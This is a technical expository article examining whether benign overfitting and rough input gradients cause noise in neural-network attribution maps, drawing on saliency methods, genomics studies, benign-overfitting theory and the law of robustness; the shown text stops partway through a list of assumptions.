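# Benign overfitting and rough input gradients as a source of noise in attribution maps

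## Attribution maps and what is meant by noise in them

An attribution map scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it affects the network's output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the map is usually a heatmap the size of the image. For a network that takes DNA, they are the letters of the sequence. Engineers use these maps to check which parts of the input a prediction depends on, and biologists use them to find stretches of DNA that have a function in the cell. Besides the expected regions, the maps often show high scores on scattered pixels or letters with no evident connection to the task. One possible explanation is benign overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data, including the mistakes, but still predicts well on new data. Memorising may make the network's output change erratically between slightly different inputs. Whether this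 explanation is right depends on several separate claims and on what "noise" in a map means.

### From a score to a map

After training, a network is a fixed function $f$. It takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a score $f(x)$. Where the network distinguishes many classes, $f$ is the score of one of them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a function for which the answer is obvious. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the partial derivatives

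$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

This vector is the input gradient. Each entry is the slope of the score with respect to one feature, with the others held fixed. Simonyan and colleagues draw it by taking the absolute value of each entry and, in a colour picture, keeping the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The result is a saliency map, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute.

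A toy network with three pixels shows the arithmetic:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + \max(0,\; x_1 + x_3 - 1).$$

The last term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is very common in deep networks. It passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. At $x = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ the score is 2 and the unit is on, so the gradient is $(3, -1, 1)$ and the saliency map is $(3, 1, 1)$. Darkening the first pixel to 0.4 switches the unit off. The gradient becomes $(2, -1, 0)$, so the third pixel's saliency drops to 0 even though its value has not changed. A real network contains many such units, and its gradient can jump wherever one of them switches.

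The function $f$ is steep at $x$ if its gradient there is large, and rough if its gradient changes quickly between nearby inputs. The largest gradient norm over all inputs is the Lipschitz constant. A linear function is not rough, however steep it is, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

### Other ways to compute the scores

The gradient concerns only infinitely small changes. Most other methods either correct it or replace it with changes of a visible size.

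- Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by $x - x'$. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
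- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise added. It comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*.
- Occlusion covers part of the input and records the change in output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the picture and watched the probability of the correct class.
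- In silico mutagenesis (ISM) is the counterpart for DNA: replace each letter by each of the three alternatives and record the change in the prediction.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random parts of the input many times over, runs the network on each damaged version, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on versions close to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the map.
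- SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveal the features one at a time, note how much each changes the expected output, and average over every possible order.
- DeepLIFT compares each unit inside the network with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, set out. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, adapts the same procedure to approximate SHAP values.

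On the toy network at $(1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$, with zero as the baseline and as the value of any missing pixel, four of these methods give four different maps:

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.33 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 2 |
| SHAP | 2.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

Every row is correct, and the function is not noisy. The first and third pixels switch the unit on together, and each method makes its own assumption about how to divide the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that all attribution methods make such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement between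 methods is therefore weak evidence of noise.

### DNA, motifs and maps with a known answer

Much of the direct evidence on overfitting and attribution maps comes from genomics. Networks take numbers as input, so researchers use one-hot encoding, which writes each letter as a single 1 and three 0s. A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). A sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers, and the gradient has 800 slopes, three quarters of them for letters that are not in the sequence. Gradient times input keeps only the slope of the letter present at each position. In silico mutagenesis (ISM), which tests every single-letter substitution, requires running the network on 600 variants of the same sequence.

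Such networks predict laboratory measurements, for instance where a cell's DNA is open to proteins. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help control which genes are active. Each binds best to certain short patterns, and biologists summarise its strong binding sites as a motif. For example, the preferred site of the human factor AP-1 is TGAGTCA. In an ideal map, those seven letters stand out and the letters around them score near zero. For a real genome, though, the correct map is unknown. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) points out that transcription factors often bind in clusters. A high score beside a known site may therefore mark a second site, but it may equally be noise.

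Synthetic sequences avoid this problem. The experimenter generates random letters, plants motifs at chosen positions, and makes the label depend only on those motifs. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) used 20,000 such sequences, each 200 letters long, in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. Positive examples contained at least three motifs drawn from a set of five, and negative examples contained motifs drawn from a larger set that included 50 others. The correct map is therefore high on the planted motifs and flat elsewhere. They graded each map by dividing the average score at the planted positions by the average of the ten highest scores outside them.

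They computed this signal-to-noise ratio for 327 networks, all of which separated the two classes almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve above 0.97, where 1 is perfect). The ratio did not correlate with accuracy. Its average for each network design ranged from 0.47 to 2.98, so in some designs the worst false scores were about twice as high as the true ones.

The ground truth is imperfect because random letters sometimes form a motif by chance. Shrikumar and colleagues traced most of their 2016 network's mistakes on similar data to these chance motifs. More seriously, the ground truth describes the task, which a network may have learned imperfectly. A false score between two motifs therefore lowers the ratio whether the method or the network caused it.

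### Two complaints that share a name

People who call a map noisy may mean that it misrepresents the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained to distinguish sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from sequences containing only one of them. The network did this well (area under the curve 0.907), so it very likely used both patterns. Gradient times input still missed GATA, while DeepLIFT recovered both patterns.

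The other complaint is that the map describes the network correctly, but the network's local behaviour does not correspond to anything in the world. A more exact method would not help, because it would still produce the unwanted scores.

Smilkov and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for the speckle in saliency maps: the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives may fluctuate meaninglessly at small scales. To support the second, they moved an image a short distance in a random direction. A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivative with respect to a single pixel changed substantially. The gradient at each point correctly describes the network's response to very small changes there, but it may not describe the response a short distance away. Whether a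 map is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the network does when its input changes, therefore depends on the size of the change.

Which complaint matters depends on the purpose of the attribution. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responds to, with a cancer biologist, who uses a model to learn about genes. They tested two versions of SHAP. The version that ignores correlations between features was a better guide to lowering an applicant's predicted risk of default. The version that follows those correlations recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, from which the researchers had simulated a drug response. Their models were linear and so had no roughness, but the distinction between the two purposes also applies to models that do. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) goes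 to one extreme by estimating attributions from data and predictions alone, without querying the model.

Suppose a network scores photographs for gazelles, and one pixel in a corner of the sky has a slope of −20, so brightening it by 0.01 lowers the gazelle score by 0.2. The saliency map shows a bright dot at that pixel. The dot is faithful, because editing the pixel and running the network again produces the predicted drop. An engineer looking for weaknesses would want to see it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what distinguishes a gazelle.

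The usual argument that a pixel is relevant if the network uses it holds for some odd-looking features, but not for a pixel that matters only because the network once had to memorise a mislabelled photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". The word has nothing to do with religion, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. It therefore helped predict the class within that data set, though it would be useless elsewhere. The pixel from the mislabelled photograph has no predictive value in the data set or outside it.

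Attribution noise is therefore best defined by the task, as a score that reflects no real dependence in the task, whether or not it correctly describes the network. By this definition, the gazelle dot is noise even though it is faithful to the network. A method that erases the dot describes gazelles better but the network worse, and a clean map alone cannot show which of them the method describes well. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they looked for an empirical test of attribution methods. Every test they could think of confused errors in the method with errors in the model or with side effects of altering the input, so they turned to axioms instead.

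### The explanation under examination

The benign-overfitting explanation belongs mainly to the second complaint: the network itself has odd local behaviour, and the map passes it on. Majdandzic and colleagues state it in their introduction, and Seitz and colleagues take it up as the motive for an experiment. Neither paper sets it out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. Networks fit label noise, meaning wrong or random labels in the training data, without losing accuracy on new data.
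2. Fitting it makes the function steep or rough.
3. The steepness or roughness reaches test inputs, which are the ones people draw maps for.
4. Attribution methods measure how the output responds to local changes in the input, and so they pick it up.

If all four hold, an accurate network can produce a map full of scores that match nothing in the task.

The two papers differ in emphasis. Majdandzic and colleagues argue that flexible networks can learn a more complex function than the task needs without performing worse on test data, and that this degrades attribution maps because they depend on the function's local properties. They use "benign overfitting" loosely, to mean that training and test performance diverge. In statistical theory, the term means that a model fits noisy training data exactly and still has close to the lowest possible test error. Seitz and colleagues attribute non-biological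 noise to roughness in the function, which they call "often associated with benign overfitting". They are most concerned about saliency maps but expect other methods to be affected too, arguing that all of them essentially quantify the effect of small changes to the sequence.

Neither paper argues separately for the third premise, and it does not follow from the first two. A function could bend sharply in a small neighbourhood of each mislabelled training example and stay smooth everywhere else, in which case maps for new inputs would be clean. The comparison of 327 networks does not show whether the premise is true either. Majdandzic and colleagues varied the activation function and the regularisation, and kept the parameters from each training run that did best on validation data. Map quality differs widely between their networks, but the experiment was not designed to make some networks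 overfit more than others.

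## What benign overfitting is

The first premise, that networks fit label noise without losing accuracy on new data, goes back to an experiment with random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A version of the Inception image network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on these labels with unchanged training settings. The researchers had expected training to stall or slow down a lot, since there was nothing left to learn. On test images the network scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

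These networks overfitted, but not benignly, because no rule could have predicted the test labels. Trained on the true labels without any regularisation (techniques that restrain fitting), Inception also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. The random-label result implies that the same architecture could have memorised all the true labels, yet it learned something general. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses both results to argue against the idea that deep networks generalise because they can effectively learn only simple functions, since such networks could not have fitted the random labels.

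Zhang and colleagues also tested the cases in between, replacing each label with a random class with some probability. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So a network can learn the signal that remains in the labels and memorise the rest. It is harder to tell how much the memorising itself adds to test error, since the error would rise with any method as correct labels become scarcer.

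### The statistical definition

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made the question precise in a setting simple enough to solve. The label $y$ is a weighted sum of the input features plus noise, and $\theta^*$ is the best possible weight vector. The excess risk of any other weight vector $\theta$ is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - x^\top\theta)^2 - (y - x^\top\theta^*)^2\right],$$

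the expected squared error on a new example minus the part that even $\theta^*$ cannot avoid. A fitted vector $\hat\theta$ interpolates if $x_i^\top\hat\theta = y_i$ for each of the $n$ training examples, noise included. Overfitting is benign if $\hat\theta$ interpolates noisy labels and $R(\hat\theta)$ nevertheless goes to zero as $n$ grows. Strictly, then, the word describes a way of learning as the data increase. A single trained network can only have an excess risk that is more or less small.

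With more weights than examples, infinitely many vectors interpolate. Bartlett and colleagues study the shortest one,

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ now stands for the list of their labels. This is a natural choice because, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes, gradient descent converges to it when all weights start at zero.

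### Where the noise goes

An illustration with round numbers shows how a perfect fit to noise can be nearly harmless. Suppose the inputs vary along one informative direction with variance 1, and along $p = 100{,}000$ further directions that have no bearing on the label, each with variance $s^2 = 0.0001$. There are $n = 1{,}000$ training examples. In so many dimensions, the uninformative parts of any two examples are almost orthogonal. To absorb the error $\varepsilon_i$ in the $i$-th label, the minimum-norm solution adds a small multiple of that example's own uninformative part $u_i$ to the weights:

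$$\frac{\varepsilon_i}{p s^2}\, u_i.$$

The squared length of $u_i$ is about $ps^2$, so the prediction on example $i$ moves by the required $\varepsilon_i$. On a new input with uninformative part $u'$, the product $u_i^\top u'$ is typically only about $s^2\sqrt{p}$, so the prediction moves by about $\varepsilon_i/\sqrt{p}$. A thousand such shifts with random signs produce a squared error of about $\sigma^2 n/p$, which is 1% of the label noise variance $\sigma^2$.

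The uninformative directions have to be weak as well as numerous. The minimum-norm solution also uses them to fit the signal, which multiplies the weight on the informative direction by about $n/(n + ps^2)$. Here $ps^2 = 10$ and the weight shrinks by 1%, but with $ps^2 = 1{,}000$ it would shrink by half.

For the general case, let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \ldots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let $T_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \ldots$ be the variance left after one removes the $k$ strongest. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks,

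$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \ldots}.$$

Both count the remaining directions, giving less weight to the feeble ones. If all the remaining variances are equal, both are simply the number of directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a fixed multiple of $n$. Up to constant factors, the fitted noise then adds

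$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the excess risk. They call the inputs benign if three ratios go to zero as $n$ grows:

- $r_0/n$, so that the total variance, measured against the strongest direction, is small relative to the sample and the signal survives;
- $k^*/n$, so that there are few strong directions for the number of examples;
- $n/R_{k^*}$, so that the weak directions far outnumber the examples and none of them dominates.

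In the illustration $k^* = 1$, and the ratios are 0.011, 0.001 and 0.01.

These conditions are hard to meet when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, because the $k$th largest variance must then shrink almost exactly like $1/k$, just fast enough for the sum of the variances to stay finite. Many more patterns of variance meet the conditions when the dimension is finite and grows faster than the sample size. The outcome also depends on the task. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, construct inputs on which the minimum-norm rule is benign for classification but not for regression. The theorem does not carry over to deep networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models in a transformed feature space, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that the transformed features violate the theorem's independence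 assumption.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Most networks in use probably do not overfit benignly in this sense. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by the test error they approach as the training set grows:

| Regime | Limiting test error in classification | Interpolating methods that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | Kernel smoothing with an infinitely sharp peak at each training point |
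| Tempered | Above the lowest possible, below chance level | One-nearest-neighbour; deep networks trained to a perfect fit |
| Catastrophic | Chance level | Gaussian kernel regression without regularisation |

Their evidence on networks is experimental. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common image network, to tell animals from vehicles with some of the training labels flipped. As they added data, test error levelled off above zero. In their classification experiments, test error on correctly labelled images eventually rose about one for one with the share of flipped labels. Even when the correct label was always 1, a small network that interpolated slightly noisy labels did not learn to output 1 everywhere.

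Stopping training early changed the result. On photographs of house numbers, networks whose training was stopped at the best moment approached zero error despite sizeable label noise. Mallinar and colleagues also tracked test error through a single training run on a regression task. It first fell almost to the optimum. Once training error dropped below the noise level, which is possible only by fitting noise, test error began to rise, then levelled off above the optimum. These results suggest that a network is close to optimal before it has memorised the noise and tempered afterwards.

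These results differ from the linear theory partly because Bartlett and colleagues mostly let the dimension grow with the sample size, whereas Mallinar and colleagues hold the dimension $d$ fixed and add examples. For two families of kernels that Mallinar and colleagues analyse, one of which describes very wide ReLU networks, the excess error shrinks like $1/d$, so it could be small for high-dimensional inputs. They leave open whether overfitting in interpolating deep networks is benign on some tasks, and their data sets were of moderate size at most.

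### The looser meaning in genomics

Training error and test error alone do not separate benign from tempered overfitting. Ranade and Sahai (2026) plot one error against the other in *The Fourth Quadrant* and place the two regimes in the same quadrant, where both errors are low. The genomics papers identify benign overfitting from roughly this information. Majdandzic and colleagues look at whether training and test performance diverge, while Seitz and colleagues look at whether validation performance plateaus as classification of the training data becomes nearly perfect. Neither criterion involves label noise or the lowest possible error.

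A network can easily pass this test and fail the strict one. Zhang and colleagues trained an unregularised Inception network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly and reached 85.75% test accuracy. They found that stopping early did not necessarily help on this data set, so test accuracy held up. But the same architecture reached 89.31% when they trained it on randomly cropped images, so the unregularised network was at least three and a half points short of what was possible.

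The harm from memorising wrong labels can also go unnoticed when validation accuracy levels off. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class genomic data set are wrong, in both the training and validation sets. A perfect predictor would agree with 90% of the validation labels. A network that has memorised its training labels and errs on 10% of new sequences, in line with the one-for-one pattern, would agree with 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Late in training, its validation accuracy may be flat at 82% while its training accuracy is 100%. This looks benign, but the network's 18% validation error is nearly double the 10% minimum. The researchers would notice the problem only if they knew the noise rate or had seen a higher peak earlier in the run.

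This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute the explanation. The premise has to be changed from "without losing accuracy" to "without losing much accuracy", and the theorems about linear regression no longer support it directly. But wrong labels visibly influence a tempered network's predictions on new inputs, which makes it more plausible that they influence the attribution maps too.

More seriously, a plateau doesn't show that the network fitted any label noise. In the synthetic sequences of Majdandzic and colleagues, the planted motifs determine the label, so the networks had hardly any wrong labels to memorise. They could still have learned accidental patterns in the random letters around the motifs. That may well degrade an attribution map, but it is a different mechanism from the one in the theory, and a remedy for wrong labels would not fix it.

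### What else can widen the gap

Training performance can pull away from validation performance for several reasons, which have different consequences for attribution maps.

Overfitting can also be harmful, and the fit to the training data doesn't show which kind has occurred. In *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, Karhadkar, George and colleagues analyse a two-layer network trained on two classes of inputs, each a shared signal plus random noise, with $k$ of the training labels flipped. Gradient descent reaches zero training loss whether the signal is strong or weak. If the signal's share of the input is at least of order $1/k$, the flips are a small enough fraction of the sample, and the dimension $d$ is at least proportional to the number of examples, then the error on new inputs is at most $e^{-Cd/k}$ for some constant $C$. If the signal's share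 is only of order $1/d$, the error is at least $1/8$. Biologists have an obvious reason to distrust the attribution maps of such an inaccurate network, whereas the benign-overfitting explanation concerns networks that pass every accuracy check.

Memorising may also be useful. Vitaly Feldman has argued that when data contain many rare subgroups, a learner may need to memorise correctly labelled examples to reach the best possible accuracy, because the only training example of a subgroup may be the only guide to the next one. If a network has memorised the label of the one sequence it has seen with a rare but functional binding site, a high score on that site in a new sequence reflects a real dependence. The score isn't attribution noise, even though it comes from memorisation. The training curve alone can't show whether a network has memorised a useful example like this or a mistake.

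The last possibility is that the network is growing more confident. Classifiers usually train on a loss that keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further just by scaling up its scores. Scaling changes no classification, but it raises the loss on validation examples the network gets wrong. An example misclassified with a score of 2 has a loss of about 2.1, and one misclassified with a score of 6 has a loss of about 6.0. Validation loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same, even if the network has memorised no wrong labels. Tripling all the scores also triples the input gradient, which makes the function steeper but leaves the pattern of the saliency map unchanged. In practice, scores may grow while the function also changes shape, so a larger gradient late in training could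 come from either or both.

### A learner that stores noise and rarely uses it

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) provides a good test of the strict definition. The task has one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant binary features. The correct label is 1 for the upper four values and 0 for the lower four, but on average 15% of labels are flipped at random. Nikolaou's memorise-and-smooth learner keeps the training set as a look-up table and returns the stored label, right or wrong, for any input in the table. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature.

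Nikolaou separates what a learner stores from what it expresses. Every interpolator stores all the label noise in its sample, which for 4,096 examples of this task comes to about 2,437 bits. To measure expression, one retrains the learner many times on fresh samples and records its prediction at a single new input. The entropy of those predictions is the expressed information, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 1 bit if the two answers are equally common. Five learners with the same training error, 0.001, came out very differently:

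| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The memorise-and-smooth learner meets the strict definition. Nikolaou proves that its excess risk goes to zero as the sample grows, provided the number of irrelevant features increases fast enough to keep repeated inputs rare. The learner is artificial, but it shows that a model can memorise its training data completely and still predict almost perfectly.

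The table holds at most 4,096 of the 524,288 possible inputs, so a new input has less than a 1% chance of being in it. To find the noise in the model's attribution maps, we can flip the 16 irrelevant features one at a time, as in silico mutagenesis (ISM) does with letters. For a new input, a false score appears only if a flip produces a stored input with a wrong label. About one new input in fifty gets a single false score, and the rest get none. For a mislabelled training example, almost any flip produces an input outside the table and reverses the prediction, so all 16 irrelevant features get the highest possible score. Spiky-smooth estimators, which add a narrow spike at each training point to a smooth function, confine the noise in a similar way when the inputs are continuous.

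One-nearest-neighbour stores just as much noise, but it copies the label of the closest training example. Flipping an irrelevant feature of a new input can change which example is closest, and the prediction may change with it, so false scores should be common. This overfitting is tempered, but minimum-norm regression shows that benign overfitting can also spoil maps. Under the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues, the fitted noise has a vanishing effect on the regression's predictions, just as in the look-up table. But the regression keeps that noise in its weights, and the weights of a linear model are its input gradient, so the noise appears in the saliency map of every input, including new ones.

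## Whether fitting noisy labels requires a steep function

The second premise of the explanation is that fitting label noise makes a function steep or rough. Given the contrast between the look-up table and the minimum-norm regression, we also have to ask how steepness or roughness is measured, and at which inputs.

### Measures of steepness and roughness

One can also define the Lipschitz constant without gradients, as the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that causes it:

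$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

A single steep region makes the Lipschitz constant large, even if real inputs almost never fall there. For this reason, Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, prefers to measure steepness by the average squared gradient over the input distribution, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$.

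The usual measure of roughness is curvature, the size of the second derivatives. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its curvature is zero inside each piece and its gradient jumps at the borders. Comparing the gradients at two inputs a fixed distance apart still measures its roughness. If every slope is at most $L$, each jump is at most $2L$, but the jumps can be very close together.

Three functions on the interval from 0 to 1 have the same Lipschitz constant and little else in common:

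| Function | Range of output | Largest slope | Average squared slope | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: $10x$ | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Ripple: $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ | 0.02 | 10 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Spike: a triangle 0.01 high and 0.002 wide, zero elsewhere | 0.01 | 10 | 0.2 | Unbounded at the corners |

Adding the ripple or the spike to a smooth function hardly changes its predictions. The ripple changes the slope at nearly every input, while the spike changes it at 0.2% of them. The average squared slope distinguishes the two cases here, but it is not always reliable. As a spike of fixed height gets narrower, its contribution to the average grows if the input has one dimension and shrinks if it has three or more.

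### Two inputs with different labels

Fitting noisy labels can require a steep function when training inputs are close together. Suppose two training examples lie a distance $r$ apart and their labels differ by $D$. A function that fits both has an average slope of $D/r$ along the straight line between them, so somewhere on that line it is at least that steep. For example, labels of 0 and 1 at a distance of 0.01 force a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them. Label noise can create such pairs by giving nearly identical inputs different labels.

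In high dimension, though, training inputs may be far apart. Two random DNA sequences of 200 letters, for example, differ at about 150 positions. With one-hot encoding, each difference adds 2 to their squared distance, so they lie about 17 apart. Even the closest pair among 20,000 such sequences almost certainly differs at more than 100 positions and so lies more than 14 apart, where a slope of 0.07 is enough to separate labels of 0 and 1. Recognising a seven-letter motif takes a steeper slope. Replacing all seven letters moves the input by only $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$, so an output that falls from 1 to 0 as a result has an average slope of 0.27. On data like the synthetic sequences of Majdandzic and colleagues, the distance between inputs therefore does not by itself require a steeper slope for memorising a label than for recognising the signal. The argument that noisy labels require a steep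 function is stronger for real genomes, which contain near-copies of the same sequence.

Adding data brings the inputs closer together, but slowly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that, for $n$ inputs inside a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, any function that fits the labels more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant at least of order $n^{1/d}$. This holds for any model with any number of parameters. For a million examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 1,000 in two dimensions and about 4 in ten. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is about 1.005, so the bound is practically no constraint.

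Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, construct a gentle interpolating network explicitly. They draw the inputs at random from the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where any two are almost certainly at least 1 apart. The labels are +1 or −1 at random, and each training input $x_i$ gets a ReLU unit of its own:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\, y_i \max(0,\; x_i \cdot x - 0.9).$$

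Each unit is active only on a small cap of the sphere around its own $x_i$, where its contribution grows from 0 at the edge to $y_i$ at the centre. Because the caps do not overlap, the network reproduces every label exactly, and its slope never exceeds 10.

### The law of robustness

That network spends one neuron on every training example. With fewer parameters, a gentle fit may not exist. Bubeck and Sellke made this precise in 2021 in their universal law of robustness, which Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restates and extends. Suppose a family of functions has $p$ parameters, and one of its members fits $n$ noisy labels with a mean squared error at least $\varepsilon$ below the noise variance. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

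$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The law rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain real noise, so that even the best possible function of the input cannot predict them exactly.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the function only a little.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 have this property.

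The proof is essentially a counting argument. Isoperimetry makes a gently sloping function nearly constant, and a nearly constant function is unlikely to match random noise. Leaving out constants, a single function chosen in advance fits the noise with probability about $e^{-n\varepsilon^2 d/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably distinct functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For at least one of them to fit, $p$ must be about as large as $n\varepsilon^2 d/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound. Larger networks may be smoother because they offer more candidate functions, which makes it more likely that a gently sloping one fits.

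CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. For the Inception network that memorised random labels with 1.65 million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 9.6. Four times as many parameters would halve this value, and 154 million would reduce it to 1. Fitting the labels at all takes on the order of $n$ parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many.

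These figures show how the bound scales but do not predict a slope. Peter's version, which has explicit constants, includes a factor of $\varepsilon/512$ and divides by the square root of a logarithm, so the slope it guarantees for that Inception network is below 0.02. It is also doubtful that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Without that assumption, Wu and colleagues get $\sqrt{n/p}$, which is 0.17 for the same network. Peter shows that a weaker form of concentration gives the original bound, but only if the number of parameters, times a logarithm, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Above that limit, the guaranteed slope falls faster as the network grows.

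The law also needs the condition on the size of the parameters, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate it. For two-layer ReLU networks, the law holds even with unbounded weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves a lower bound for them of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $m$ is the number of neurons.

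Classifiers can also avoid a steep function because they only have to get the sign of the score right. A network can fit a wrong label with a score of 0.01 instead of 1, which shrinks $D$ in the two-point argument. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers and again finds that on the order of $nd$ parameters are needed. A classifier that fits its training data with fewer parameters must have either a steep score function or low confidence in its predictions.

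### Overfitting in a fixed dimension

The law of robustness applies to any function that fits the noise, whether or not it predicts well on new data. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) study when a function can fit the noise and still predict well, as the number of examples grows and the dimension stays fixed. They conclude that this benign overfitting is possible if and only if the function's derivatives are large enough.

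Their setting is kernel regression, which predicts by adding up bumps, one centred on each training example. The kernel $k(x, x_i)$ gives the shape of the bump around $x_i$, and training chooses the heights. To measure the derivatives they use a Sobolev norm, which adds up the squared size of the function and of all its derivatives up to some order $s$, averaged over the input region. The negative half of the result assumes the following:

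- The inputs fill a bounded region, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in it.
- Each label is a smooth function of the input plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.
- The kernel corresponds to a Sobolev norm with $s$ between $d/2$ and $3d/4$.
- The fitted function has a training error below $\sigma^2$ by some fixed fraction.
- Its norm is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest norm with which the kernel can interpolate the data.

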